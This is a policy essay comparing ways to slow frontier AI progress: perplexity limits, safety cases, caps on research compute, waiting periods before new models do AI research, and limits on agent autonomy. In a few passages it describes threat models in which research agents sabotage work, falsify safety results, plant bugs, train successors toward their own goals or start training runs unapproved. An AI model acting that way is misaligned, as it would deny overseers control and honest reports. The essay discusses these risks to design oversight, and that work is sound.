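A freeze could instead start when models reach a certain level of ability, however much compute that took. Many developers already promise something like this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies share commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the company has suitable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of risk, even if the company never plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding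 each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and kept preparing the model for release. The threshold therefore set a condition for continuing, and OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition.

The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November would use a more general measure, perplexity. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set value.

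Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method as well as when the developer buys more chips. Progress in methods therefore counts toward the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer idea of the company's position, which may make other developers reluctant to do the same.

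Kaplan agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would have three drawbacks. One is that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the argument, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
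|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.9, they would have given up GPT-4.5 but could still have built o1 and o3, which were both more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or the format of the test. The companies already cannot compare their losses directly, because each measures loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable. The remaining objection is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's account from August supports this concern. The company had counted frontier reinforcement learning runs among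 its highest-risk work, because they can give very capable models access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some quantitative support for the first objection. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and a limit might change the rate, since developers would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

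Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this dispute suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But a regulator who adopts several measures has to decide what to do when they give different results. A developer whose model exceeded the limit on only one of them would have obvious grounds for appeal.

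### Approval by safety case

A regulator could avoid choosing a single number by requiring each developer to make a safety case for its next step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases. An AI developer might have to show that its training environment can contain the model and that its monitoring would catch escape attempts. If independent reviewers found the argument unconvincing, work would stop until the developer fixed the problem.

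OpenAI endorsed part of this idea on 28 September, while its own training was halted. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour and makes the rigour of aviation difficult to match.

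The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong way to slow AI down at present. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mainly discusses rules that block the deployment of dangerous models. Such rules do nothing to stop someone from stealing a company's methods and building a dangerous model. They may also take effect too late, when a developer is already close to the danger and has little time to stop. Other countries would have less reason to believe a promise to stop later than a costly halt now. A company that feared a bad result might also avoid tests that could reveal a dangerous ability.

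This criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's version, because that version takes effect during training. But it is still open to Westover's other main objection, that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and might approve dangerous projects or favour some companies over others. A case written before training has an extra weakness, because its writers must predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave.

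A drafter could answer that uncertainty is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. A safety-case rule would require the company to explain why its training run was not dangerous, whereas in 2010 the Interior Department had to explain why every deepwater rig was. If no developer could write a convincing case, all training covered by the rule would stop. Westover also acknowledges this possibility, and counts an overly long pause as a risk of the rule. To refuse a case, the regulator would still need reasons that could hold up in court, and these would be difficult to give without an agreed standard for what a good case contains.

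The group does not oppose giving the government the power to block a model. Amodei wants that power to cover training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, with a defined process to avoid arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. As a stopgap, Westover would limit the research itself, either by keeping recent models out of it or by cutting the compute developers may spend on it, possibly to zero.

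## Limiting the compute used for AI research

A government could limit how much compute a developer uses for research of any kind, instead of forbidding particular training runs. Experiments, data generation and research agents all run on chips, so this limit would cover the work that continues while a large training run is on hold. Somebody would have to classify everything the developer's chips do as either research or another use.

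### Where the compute goes

Larsen and Dean want frontier developers to publish such a breakdown regularly. Their example shows one developer's breakdown with no limit, and then with capabilities work held to 20% of its compute.

| Use of compute | No limit | With limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the exchanges later used in training | 2% | 1% |
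| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, as well as training runs and the internal inference that supports them. It also includes customer exchanges that feed into training, so the capabilities total is 66% without the limit and 20% with it. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define the category crisply, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can do work that greatly improves capabilities under another heading.

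Some internal compute use is hard to classify, because an agent that prepares the company's accounts may run on the same chips as an agent that designs experiments. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests counting any compute that the company controls or pays for, if the results benefit its research. That rule would exclude compute used for the accounts but include compute used by a competitor's model that the company rents to write research code.

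### A full pause and a partial cap

The strictest limit would require all compute in use to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes this as the first and simplest step a government could take. Companies would have to leave idle any chips they could not use for customers, and they could not train a frontier model. The group thinks the US government could order this with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready. Read literally, the order would also stop safety research and checks for misuse, so it would need exceptions.

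Some progress would continue despite limits on compute. People could still find ways to run existing models with less compute, so each chip could do more work once research resumed. A developer that expected the pause could also generate a large stock of training data beforehand and use it afterwards.

A customer could also help a developer get around the limit by buying access to its model, using it to generate training data or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, and sending back the graded results. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer could also do its research on another company's publicly available model. Many such models would be available to rent if every frontier developer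 had to sell all its compute.

A partial cap lets some research continue. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call the estimate rough. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress keeps accelerating. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

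An estimate like this depends on several assumptions, which the AI Futures Project spelled out when it modelled a similar restriction in the summer. In that version, developers had to use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research. The group assumed that:

- the restriction begins when AI can fully automate software engineering
- developers spend the remaining 5% on capabilities research
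- the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% would
- without the restriction, progress would follow the median forecast of one of two members of the group

The third assumption alone doubles the research compute in the model. The fourth matters because a cap slows whatever progress would have happened without it. The same cap produces a very different delay if the intelligence explosion would have been slow or would never have happened.

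The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research.

A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a developer's stock of chips grows. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. A developer that doubled its chips every year would return to its original amount of research compute in a little over two years, though it would still have far less than it would have had without the cap. It could get there sooner by buying more chips to serve customers, since every 85 chips it adds for other uses would allow it 15 more for research.

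*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limiting the amount of compute a company uses for research each year, rather than the percentage of its compute that goes to research. The government could raise the limit at whatever rate it chose, and tax research compute more heavily as a company approached it. Companies could earn a higher limit with an approved safety case. But an absolute limit gives a developer a reason to split into several companies, each with its own allowance, so the government would have to count related companies together. The limit would also restrict only the largest developers at first, which would help smaller ones catch up.

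### How much a cap would slow research

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI systems. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it about 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

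If a cap cuts research compute from 64% to 15% of a developer's total, the developer keeps 15/64, or 0.234, of its research compute. With labour unchanged, research runs at 0.234^0.45, or about 52%, of its old speed. Research that would have taken 13 months would then take 25, and the 12-month difference happens to match the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate.

But labour would probably fall too, because research agents run on chips that count towards the cap. If agents did all the work and their labour shrank in proportion to compute, speed would fall to 0.234^0.55 × 0.234^0.45 = 0.234, or about 23%. The cap would then add a year to research that would otherwise have taken about four months. The table also includes a case in which people supply half the labour and keep working as before.

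| Share of compute allowed for capabilities research | Speed if labour is unchanged | Speed if AI supplied half the labour | Speed if AI supplied all the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (no cap) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 59% | 47% | 31% |
| 15% | 52% | 40% | 23% |
| 5% | 32% | 23% | 8% |

A developer would try to beat the figures in the right-hand column. It could shift compute between experiments and agents, depending on which helped more, and it could also improve the agents. According to the formula, a developer under a 15% cap would return to its old speed if its labour became about 3.3 times as productive. A cap set for today's agents could therefore become too loose within a few generations of models.

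However, the formula covers only software progress, meaning better methods and data. A cap also leaves less compute for training the models that use those methods, so capabilities would slow by more than the table shows. The exponents are the least certain part, because they describe small changes around the way developers work now and may not hold for a cut of three-quarters.

### Does research really depend on compute?

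Some evidence suggests that researchers need surprisingly little compute to develop good ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, it estimates how much compute the experiments in the paper that introduced it used and how powerful the hardware was.

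The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model, though some briefly needed a lot of hardware. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if no project could have used more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips.

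Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would probably have to combine them with other legal restrictions. This was an inconvenient result for someone who works at MIRI, which favours strict limits on AI development.

However, the study measured only the compute a single successful project used. It left out failed experiments, which published papers often don't report, and much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. It also left out reinforcement learning and anything that closed developers kept secret. And a frontier developer under a 15% cap would still have far more than eight chips. It could carry out nearly any project on Barnett's list, but fewer of them at a time. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it would be to stop small groups from making discoveries than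 of how much a cap would slow a large developer.

The amount of compute used to develop new ideas is also rising. Barnett found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical project in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and caps around that level might then slow progress. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow, and most software progress might come from better data. If so, the half of the listed improvements that could still be developed under a strict cap could account for much less than half of the progress.

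### Forecasts that put compute first

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

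In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments, and improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. When both trends are steady, the mathematics gives a simple result:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale. To test part of this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in each family, as the theory predicts, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they forecast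 that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, they forecast a delay of seven years.

This result concerns the growth of compute, so a one-off cut would have a limited effect. Suppose a cap reduces research and training compute by a factor of 4.3, and compute then resumes doubling every year. In the model, progress eventually returns to its old rate, a little over two years behind schedule. To keep progress slow, a government would also have to limit the growth of research compute.

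The model also assumes much of what a supporter of caps would like to prove, because it treats experiments as the only input to better algorithms and so rules out an intelligence explosion driven by AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and in an appendix they add human labour to the model. Slower compute growth then matters less if labour keeps growing quickly. One would expect research agents to produce that kind of growth, so the forecasts are most useful for a period in which agents contribute little.

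### What sped up Anthropic

The best recent evidence about agents' contribution comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

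METR's estimate of a two-fold speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other developers.

Tadepalli argues that a cap on compute would still target a cause of this acceleration, even if AI labour appears to be the main one, because METR ruled out training compute but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. When AI doubles the number of ideas a team can test, the company has good reason to double the chips available for testing them. By the formula above, labour then contributes 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI labour, 36% to research compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

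Tadepalli inferred the increase from what a sensible company would do, since the public evidence doesn't show how much compute Anthropic actually moved to research. The calculation also assumes that chips don't become more expensive as a company uses more of them. If they do, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the gain.

The two accounts are closer than the percentages suggest. In Tadepalli's version, Anthropic added compute because AI had made compute more useful, so AI still set off the whole process. A drafter needs to know how fast research would have been without the extra compute. According to the formula, doubling labour alone would have made research 1.46 times as fast, instead of twice as fast, so a cap on compute would have prevented a good part of the acceleration even though AI started it.

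Whether faster progress is attributed to automation or to compute could also matter in law. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If a government copied the wording into the trigger for a pause, a developer could use an argument like Tadepalli's to claim that the trigger had not been met.

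Perhaps neither agents nor experiment compute explains most of the change. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar two-fold acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were still too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, a drafter can learn little from the acceleration about what a compute cap would do.

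### Whether better ideas can replace compute

The effectiveness of a compute cap depends on how far research labour can replace the missing compute. Economists call two inputs gross complements when more of one does little good without more of the other, and gross substitutes when one can largely replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that compute and research labour are not necessarily complements. Researchers with more time to think could design each experiment more carefully and run only the promising ones.

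Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month and five of them lead to an improvement. Under a 15% cap, it would have enough compute for about 23. To keep finding five improvements a month, it would have to raise its success rate from 5% to about 22%. Agents with good research judgement might achieve that. Agents that mostly write code faster would not, because the team would still be short of compute.

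If every improvement needed a fixed amount of experimentation, a developer under a 15% cap could never exceed 23% of its old speed, however much labour it added. If careful thought could replace most experiments, the developer might hardly slow down. The formula falls between these two cases because its constant exponents mean that enough extra labour can always make up for lost compute, but each further gain takes more labour.

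Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the two-fold acceleration as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because more labour apparently produced it without hitting a compute shortage. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, or that progress will slow if developers cannot keep making their training runs larger. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labour, the acceleration is weaker evidence even against the strongest claims. It shows what more labour can do when compute is available, and a cap would make compute scarcer.

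### Training freezes and compute freezes compared

A training freeze allows most research to continue. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts final training runs at about 10% of research compute, based on one estimate for one company in one year. Lifland calls the improvements that accumulate during the freeze a software overhang. They could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and competitors could steal them in the meantime.

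A compute cap slows the build-up of these improvements, but a partial cap may not prevent a successor model. If final runs take 10% of the research share in Larsen and Dean's example, they use about 6% of all the developer's compute. Under a 15% cap, the developer could still train its next model and have about 9% left for everything else. The essay therefore recommends a separate limit on individual training runs, even with a cap in place. Neither measure restricts people working with pen and paper, or developers that the law doesn't cover.

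The training freeze is much easier to enforce, because it covers a few very large jobs that a company would have trouble disguising. The partial cap requires someone to classify an enormous number of smaller jobs, and a developer could label research as customer use. Developers already track their compute closely, which helps, and an auditor can make a rough check by subtracting customer use from the company's total. The full pause is simpler to enforce than the partial cap, because an inspector would only need to establish whether a job served a real customer, not what kind of research it was.

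Unlike a training freeze, a compute freeze prevents a developer from moving its spare chips to experiments. The developer has to use them for customers or exempt work, or switch them off. If enough customers want to buy, the revenue from serving them makes the freeze easier to bear than you would expect from the size of the cut.

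## Limiting which models may do research, and how autonomously

A compute cap restricts research less as research agents improve, so a government might also restrict the agents directly. It could require a developer to wait before using its newest model for research, or limit how autonomously all its agents may work. Research would continue under both rules, and its speed would depend on how much the developer relies on its newest model or on unattended agents.

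### How a waiting period slows research

In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period as part of an outline for legislation. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer would not be allowed to use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. During the wait, the developer could sell the model and use it for safety research, and older models could keep doing routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Anthropic is already experimenting with a 14-day wait for each of its models that advances the frontier.

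Researchers don't stop work during the wait. They carry on with the previous model, so the developer loses only the difference between the two. Suppose the new model would make research *g* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *W* days, the team does work that would have taken *W*/*g* days with the new model, so:

delay per model = *W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

A 60-day wait sets research back about 5 days if the new model would speed it up by 10%, and 30 days if it would double the speed. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour makes progress only about 46% faster, so even a model that doubled the output of the entire research staff would set the developer back about 19 days. The loss gets close to 60 days only if the old model is so far behind that research with it makes almost no progress by comparison.

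These losses accumulate, because a developer that finishes one model late also starts using the next one late. They also grow if progress accelerates. A model from 60 days ago is nearly as good as the newest when progress is slow, but may be far behind when it is fast. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the rule has its largest effect when self-improvement is fast and therefore most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research may also find the rule easier to accept, since they should expect it to have little effect.

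### What 14 or 60 days would gain

The published estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland used it to estimate delays to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
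|---|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The choice of milestone probably explains most of the difference. A later milestone takes more generations of models to reach, and each generation has its own waiting period. Lifland's delay is roughly one waiting period for full research automation and a little under two for white-collar automation. Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence is between two and three.

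The estimates share a forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Lifland's figures are also medians with a lot of uncertainty. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording would cover fewer models.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but thinks that even the 14-day trial would have a noticeable effect if Anthropic kept it up, and that it gives the company useful practice.

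The Swedish mathematician Häggström is much more critical of the 14-day trial in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström supposes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI six generations after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits come to 84 days, which Häggström considers a miserable offer from a company that could abandon the project altogether.

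Even 84 days is probably too high, because that figure is correct only if research stops completely during the waits. If each generation of models made research 46% faster and work continued with the previous model, six waits would delay research by about 27 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about four to six months, compared with 12 to 18 months if research stopped completely. Häggström's main objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and this doesn't depend on the length of the delay.

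### Longer waits and where to start the clock

In the summer, the AI Futures Project suggested letting models do AI research, or help with it, only after perhaps nine months had passed since they finished training. A developer that came under this rule today could use only models it had finished by early March for such work, whereas a 60-day wait would allow models finished by early October. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February, so the nine-month rule could undo much of the automation since then, though perhaps not all of it, because staff have also had time to learn how to use agents well.

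Another reason the group wants a long wait is that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage research, or train its successor to pursue the model's own goals instead of the developer's. If only older models do research, that danger arrives later. The public would also probably get each model before the developer used it for research, which would give society more time to react.

A government could instead set a fixed ceiling and bar any model above a certain capability score from AI research. This could eventually hold research agents at one level while models for customers kept improving. The AI Futures Project doubts that a country acting alone could keep a fixed ceiling in place unless the ceiling was fairly high. At the extreme, a government could ban all use of AI in AI research.

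A rule based on when a model "finished training" would cause disputes, because developers save copies throughout training and often train a model further after release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead suggests starting a waiting period when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters. During that period, the developer could use that copy internally only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.

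The developer could keep training the model during the wait. A ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer copies for testing, and better methods would accumulate in the meantime. Without this exemption for training, a ban on internal use could also stop reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's own output.

Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would let a developer that finished a slightly better model every month argue that none was significantly better than the one before. annawang's version would prevent this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would accumulate until the rule applied. But any change to a model's parameters changes its hash, so a developer that fixed a flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait would have to start again, which would give it a reason to leave minor flaws alone. annawang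 would let the auditor release a particular copy early in an emergency, but only to respond to a specific incident.

Some writers would require developers to release a model publicly before using it for AI research. Patel (2026), a podcast host, proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a developer should have to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Otherwise, Patel expects developers to keep their best models to themselves as self-improvement speeds up. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would limit developers to publicly released models for their own research. Using METR's data on Anthropic, Brinton found that internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of public ones on a capability index between late February and late September. Brinton doesn't think closing that gap would slow progress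 enough by itself.

One objection is that a model might be too dangerous to release, for instance because a determined user could get its help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that if a developer's safeguards are not good enough for public release, the developer should not rely on them while the model builds something more powerful. This is a good answer to the worry that the model itself will misbehave, but a weaker one to the worry about misuse by the public, because a developer can vet its own staff.

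An auditor enforcing any of these rules would have to decide whether what a model did counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. But a developer could run its new model on unmonitored chips, so Lifland argues that even a waiting period requires verified records of compute.

### Limits on what agents do alone

An autonomy limit would let a developer use its newest model immediately, as long as people stayed involved. A ban on research with no human involvement would not have affected Anthropic's research in August, when Claude did none of it fully on its own. To change current practice, the limit would have to restrict work that Claude led under human supervision.

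The order could require human approval before an agent starts a training run, including the small runs used as experiments. Suppose agents propose 10,000 experiments a day and the developer has 50 reviewers, who spend 10 minutes on each one. Each reviewer could review 48 experiments in an eight-hour day, so together they could review 2,400. The backlog would grow by 7,600 experiments a day.

The developer could solve this by employing 209 reviewers, cutting each review to 2.4 minutes, or running fewer experiments. An approval rule therefore slows research only as long as reviewers are scarce and careful. If the order exempted small experiments and only 5% of cases needed approval, the original 50 reviewers could spend 48 minutes on each. But agents can make a lot of progress through small experiments, and a developer could split a large one into exempt parts.

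A cap on unattended working time would require people to check on agents regularly. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, agents worked a total of 800 hours. A 10-minute check after each hour of an agent's work would have taken one person about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. That would be a real burden, though perhaps an acceptable one given how well the agents did.

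A cap on an agent's hours, however, is a poor limit on what it can do, because a faster model gets more done in an hour and an agent could pass its task to a new agent just before its time ran out. A cap on the number of agents has a similar weakness, because a developer could give each agent a better model or run it faster. To enforce either cap, an inspector would have to trace which agent started which. The compute records that Larsen and Dean propose would include this.

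The order could also deny agents any authority over a successor model's training. Agents could still write code, test ideas and suggest settings, but a person would have to choose the data, size and schedule of the run, approve any changes and decide when to stop it. In the earlier example, where an agent planned a training run, the manager's approval of the budget would no longer be enough.

A developer makes these decisions far less often than it runs experiments, so people could give each one proper attention. The developer would also lose little by following the rule while people remain better than agents at choosing what to try. If agents became better at this, staff would have good reason to accept whatever an agent suggested, and the person formally in charge would have very little influence.

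### What counts as meaningful approval

In 2024 a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" remained unclear. Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, describes several ways agents could undermine human oversight. An agent with the wrong goals might falsify the results of a safety experiment or put bugs in code. A person who relied on that agent's report could then approve a training run without knowing what it would do.

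Clymer and colleagues don't define approval, but a drafter could start from their recommendations. They want developers to understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, even when agents do the work. Developers should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Developers should also be able to detect an agent that starts a training run without permission, since requiring approval does little if agents can get around it.

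This standard is far more demanding than requiring a signature. A reviewer with 10 minutes could check the size and stated purpose of an experiment, but could not understand thousands of lines of new code. If the reviewer used another model to summarise the code, the developer would need a good reason to trust that model too. An order that required real understanding would allow far fewer than 2,400 approvals a day, unless it let people approve experiments in groups. Group approval is risky because experiments that look harmless individually can together produce a much better training method.

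EU data-protection law limits when companies can make important decisions about people solely by automated means. Regulators have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An AI research order could borrow this test and also require that the reviewer have enough time and direct access to the code and results.

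An inspector would still find it hard to tell whether reviewers were checking requests carefully or approving them out of habit, because a high approval rate could also mean that the agents were making sensible requests. The inspector could plant requests that reviewers ought to refuse, as airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. This would measure whether reviewers catch known kinds of mistakes, but a capable agent might make an unfamiliar one.

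### Waiting periods and compute caps compared

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It responds partly to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and prefers to block the internal use of new models. Elifland and romeo belong to the AI Futures Project, which had proposed a 15% compute cap a week earlier, so they were not neutral, but they said they might well change their minds.

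A compute cap slows research immediately because it takes chips away from experiments. A waiting period has little effect at first if the previous model is nearly as good as the new one, but its effect grows as models improve faster. This could make a waiting period more useful late in an intelligence explosion, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. In the group's modelling, the nine-month wait slowed progress less than compute limits did while models were weaker, and more once they were stronger.

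Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on compute to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days gains a few months at most. But this compares a severe cap with a fairly mild wait, and a nine-month wait would reduce the difference. Tadepalli favours limits on compute because research compute may have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. But if Anthropic added that compute because its agents had improved, weaker agents would give it less reason to add more.

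The two rules can work together, because a waiting period reduces research labour and a cap mainly reduces the compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a waiting period that halved research labour would slow research to about 68% of its old speed, a 15% cap alone would slow it to 52%, and both together would slow it to about 36%.

In the summer, the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either limits on compute or limits on which models do research. By November, elifland and romeo thought a combination would be best if politics allowed it. If one of the two were much easier to pass, they would push for that one, because they consider the policies about equally good.

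## Exempting safety research

Under almost every proposal, a developer subject to a compute cap or a waiting period could continue safety research. The exemption follows from the reason for slowing down, which for Amodei is to let work on preventing the risks keep up with capabilities. If a pause stopped safety research too, developers would end it with the same dangerous models and no better idea of how to control them.

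Safety research is hard to exempt because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A developer that has lost most of its research compute also has a strong incentive to describe its favourite project as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator will struggle to separate the two because the company knows far more about its own work. Its customers-only pause therefore has no exemption for safety research, although the group would like to allow some if possible.

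### Four projects

Suppose an order exempts research that makes AI systems safer and has little effect on capability, and four teams at a frontier developer ask to continue.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its output. Studying a finished model this way doesn't improve any model during the project, but the findings can suggest how to build a better one. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small parts of a model that detect a repeated sequence and predict how it will continue. A team led from Stanford then used tests based on this ability to find out why a rival type of model performed worse, and designed an improved version called H3. An order could still reasonably exempt interpretability, because a developer would need further experiments to turn such a finding into a better model,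 and those experiments would not be exempt.

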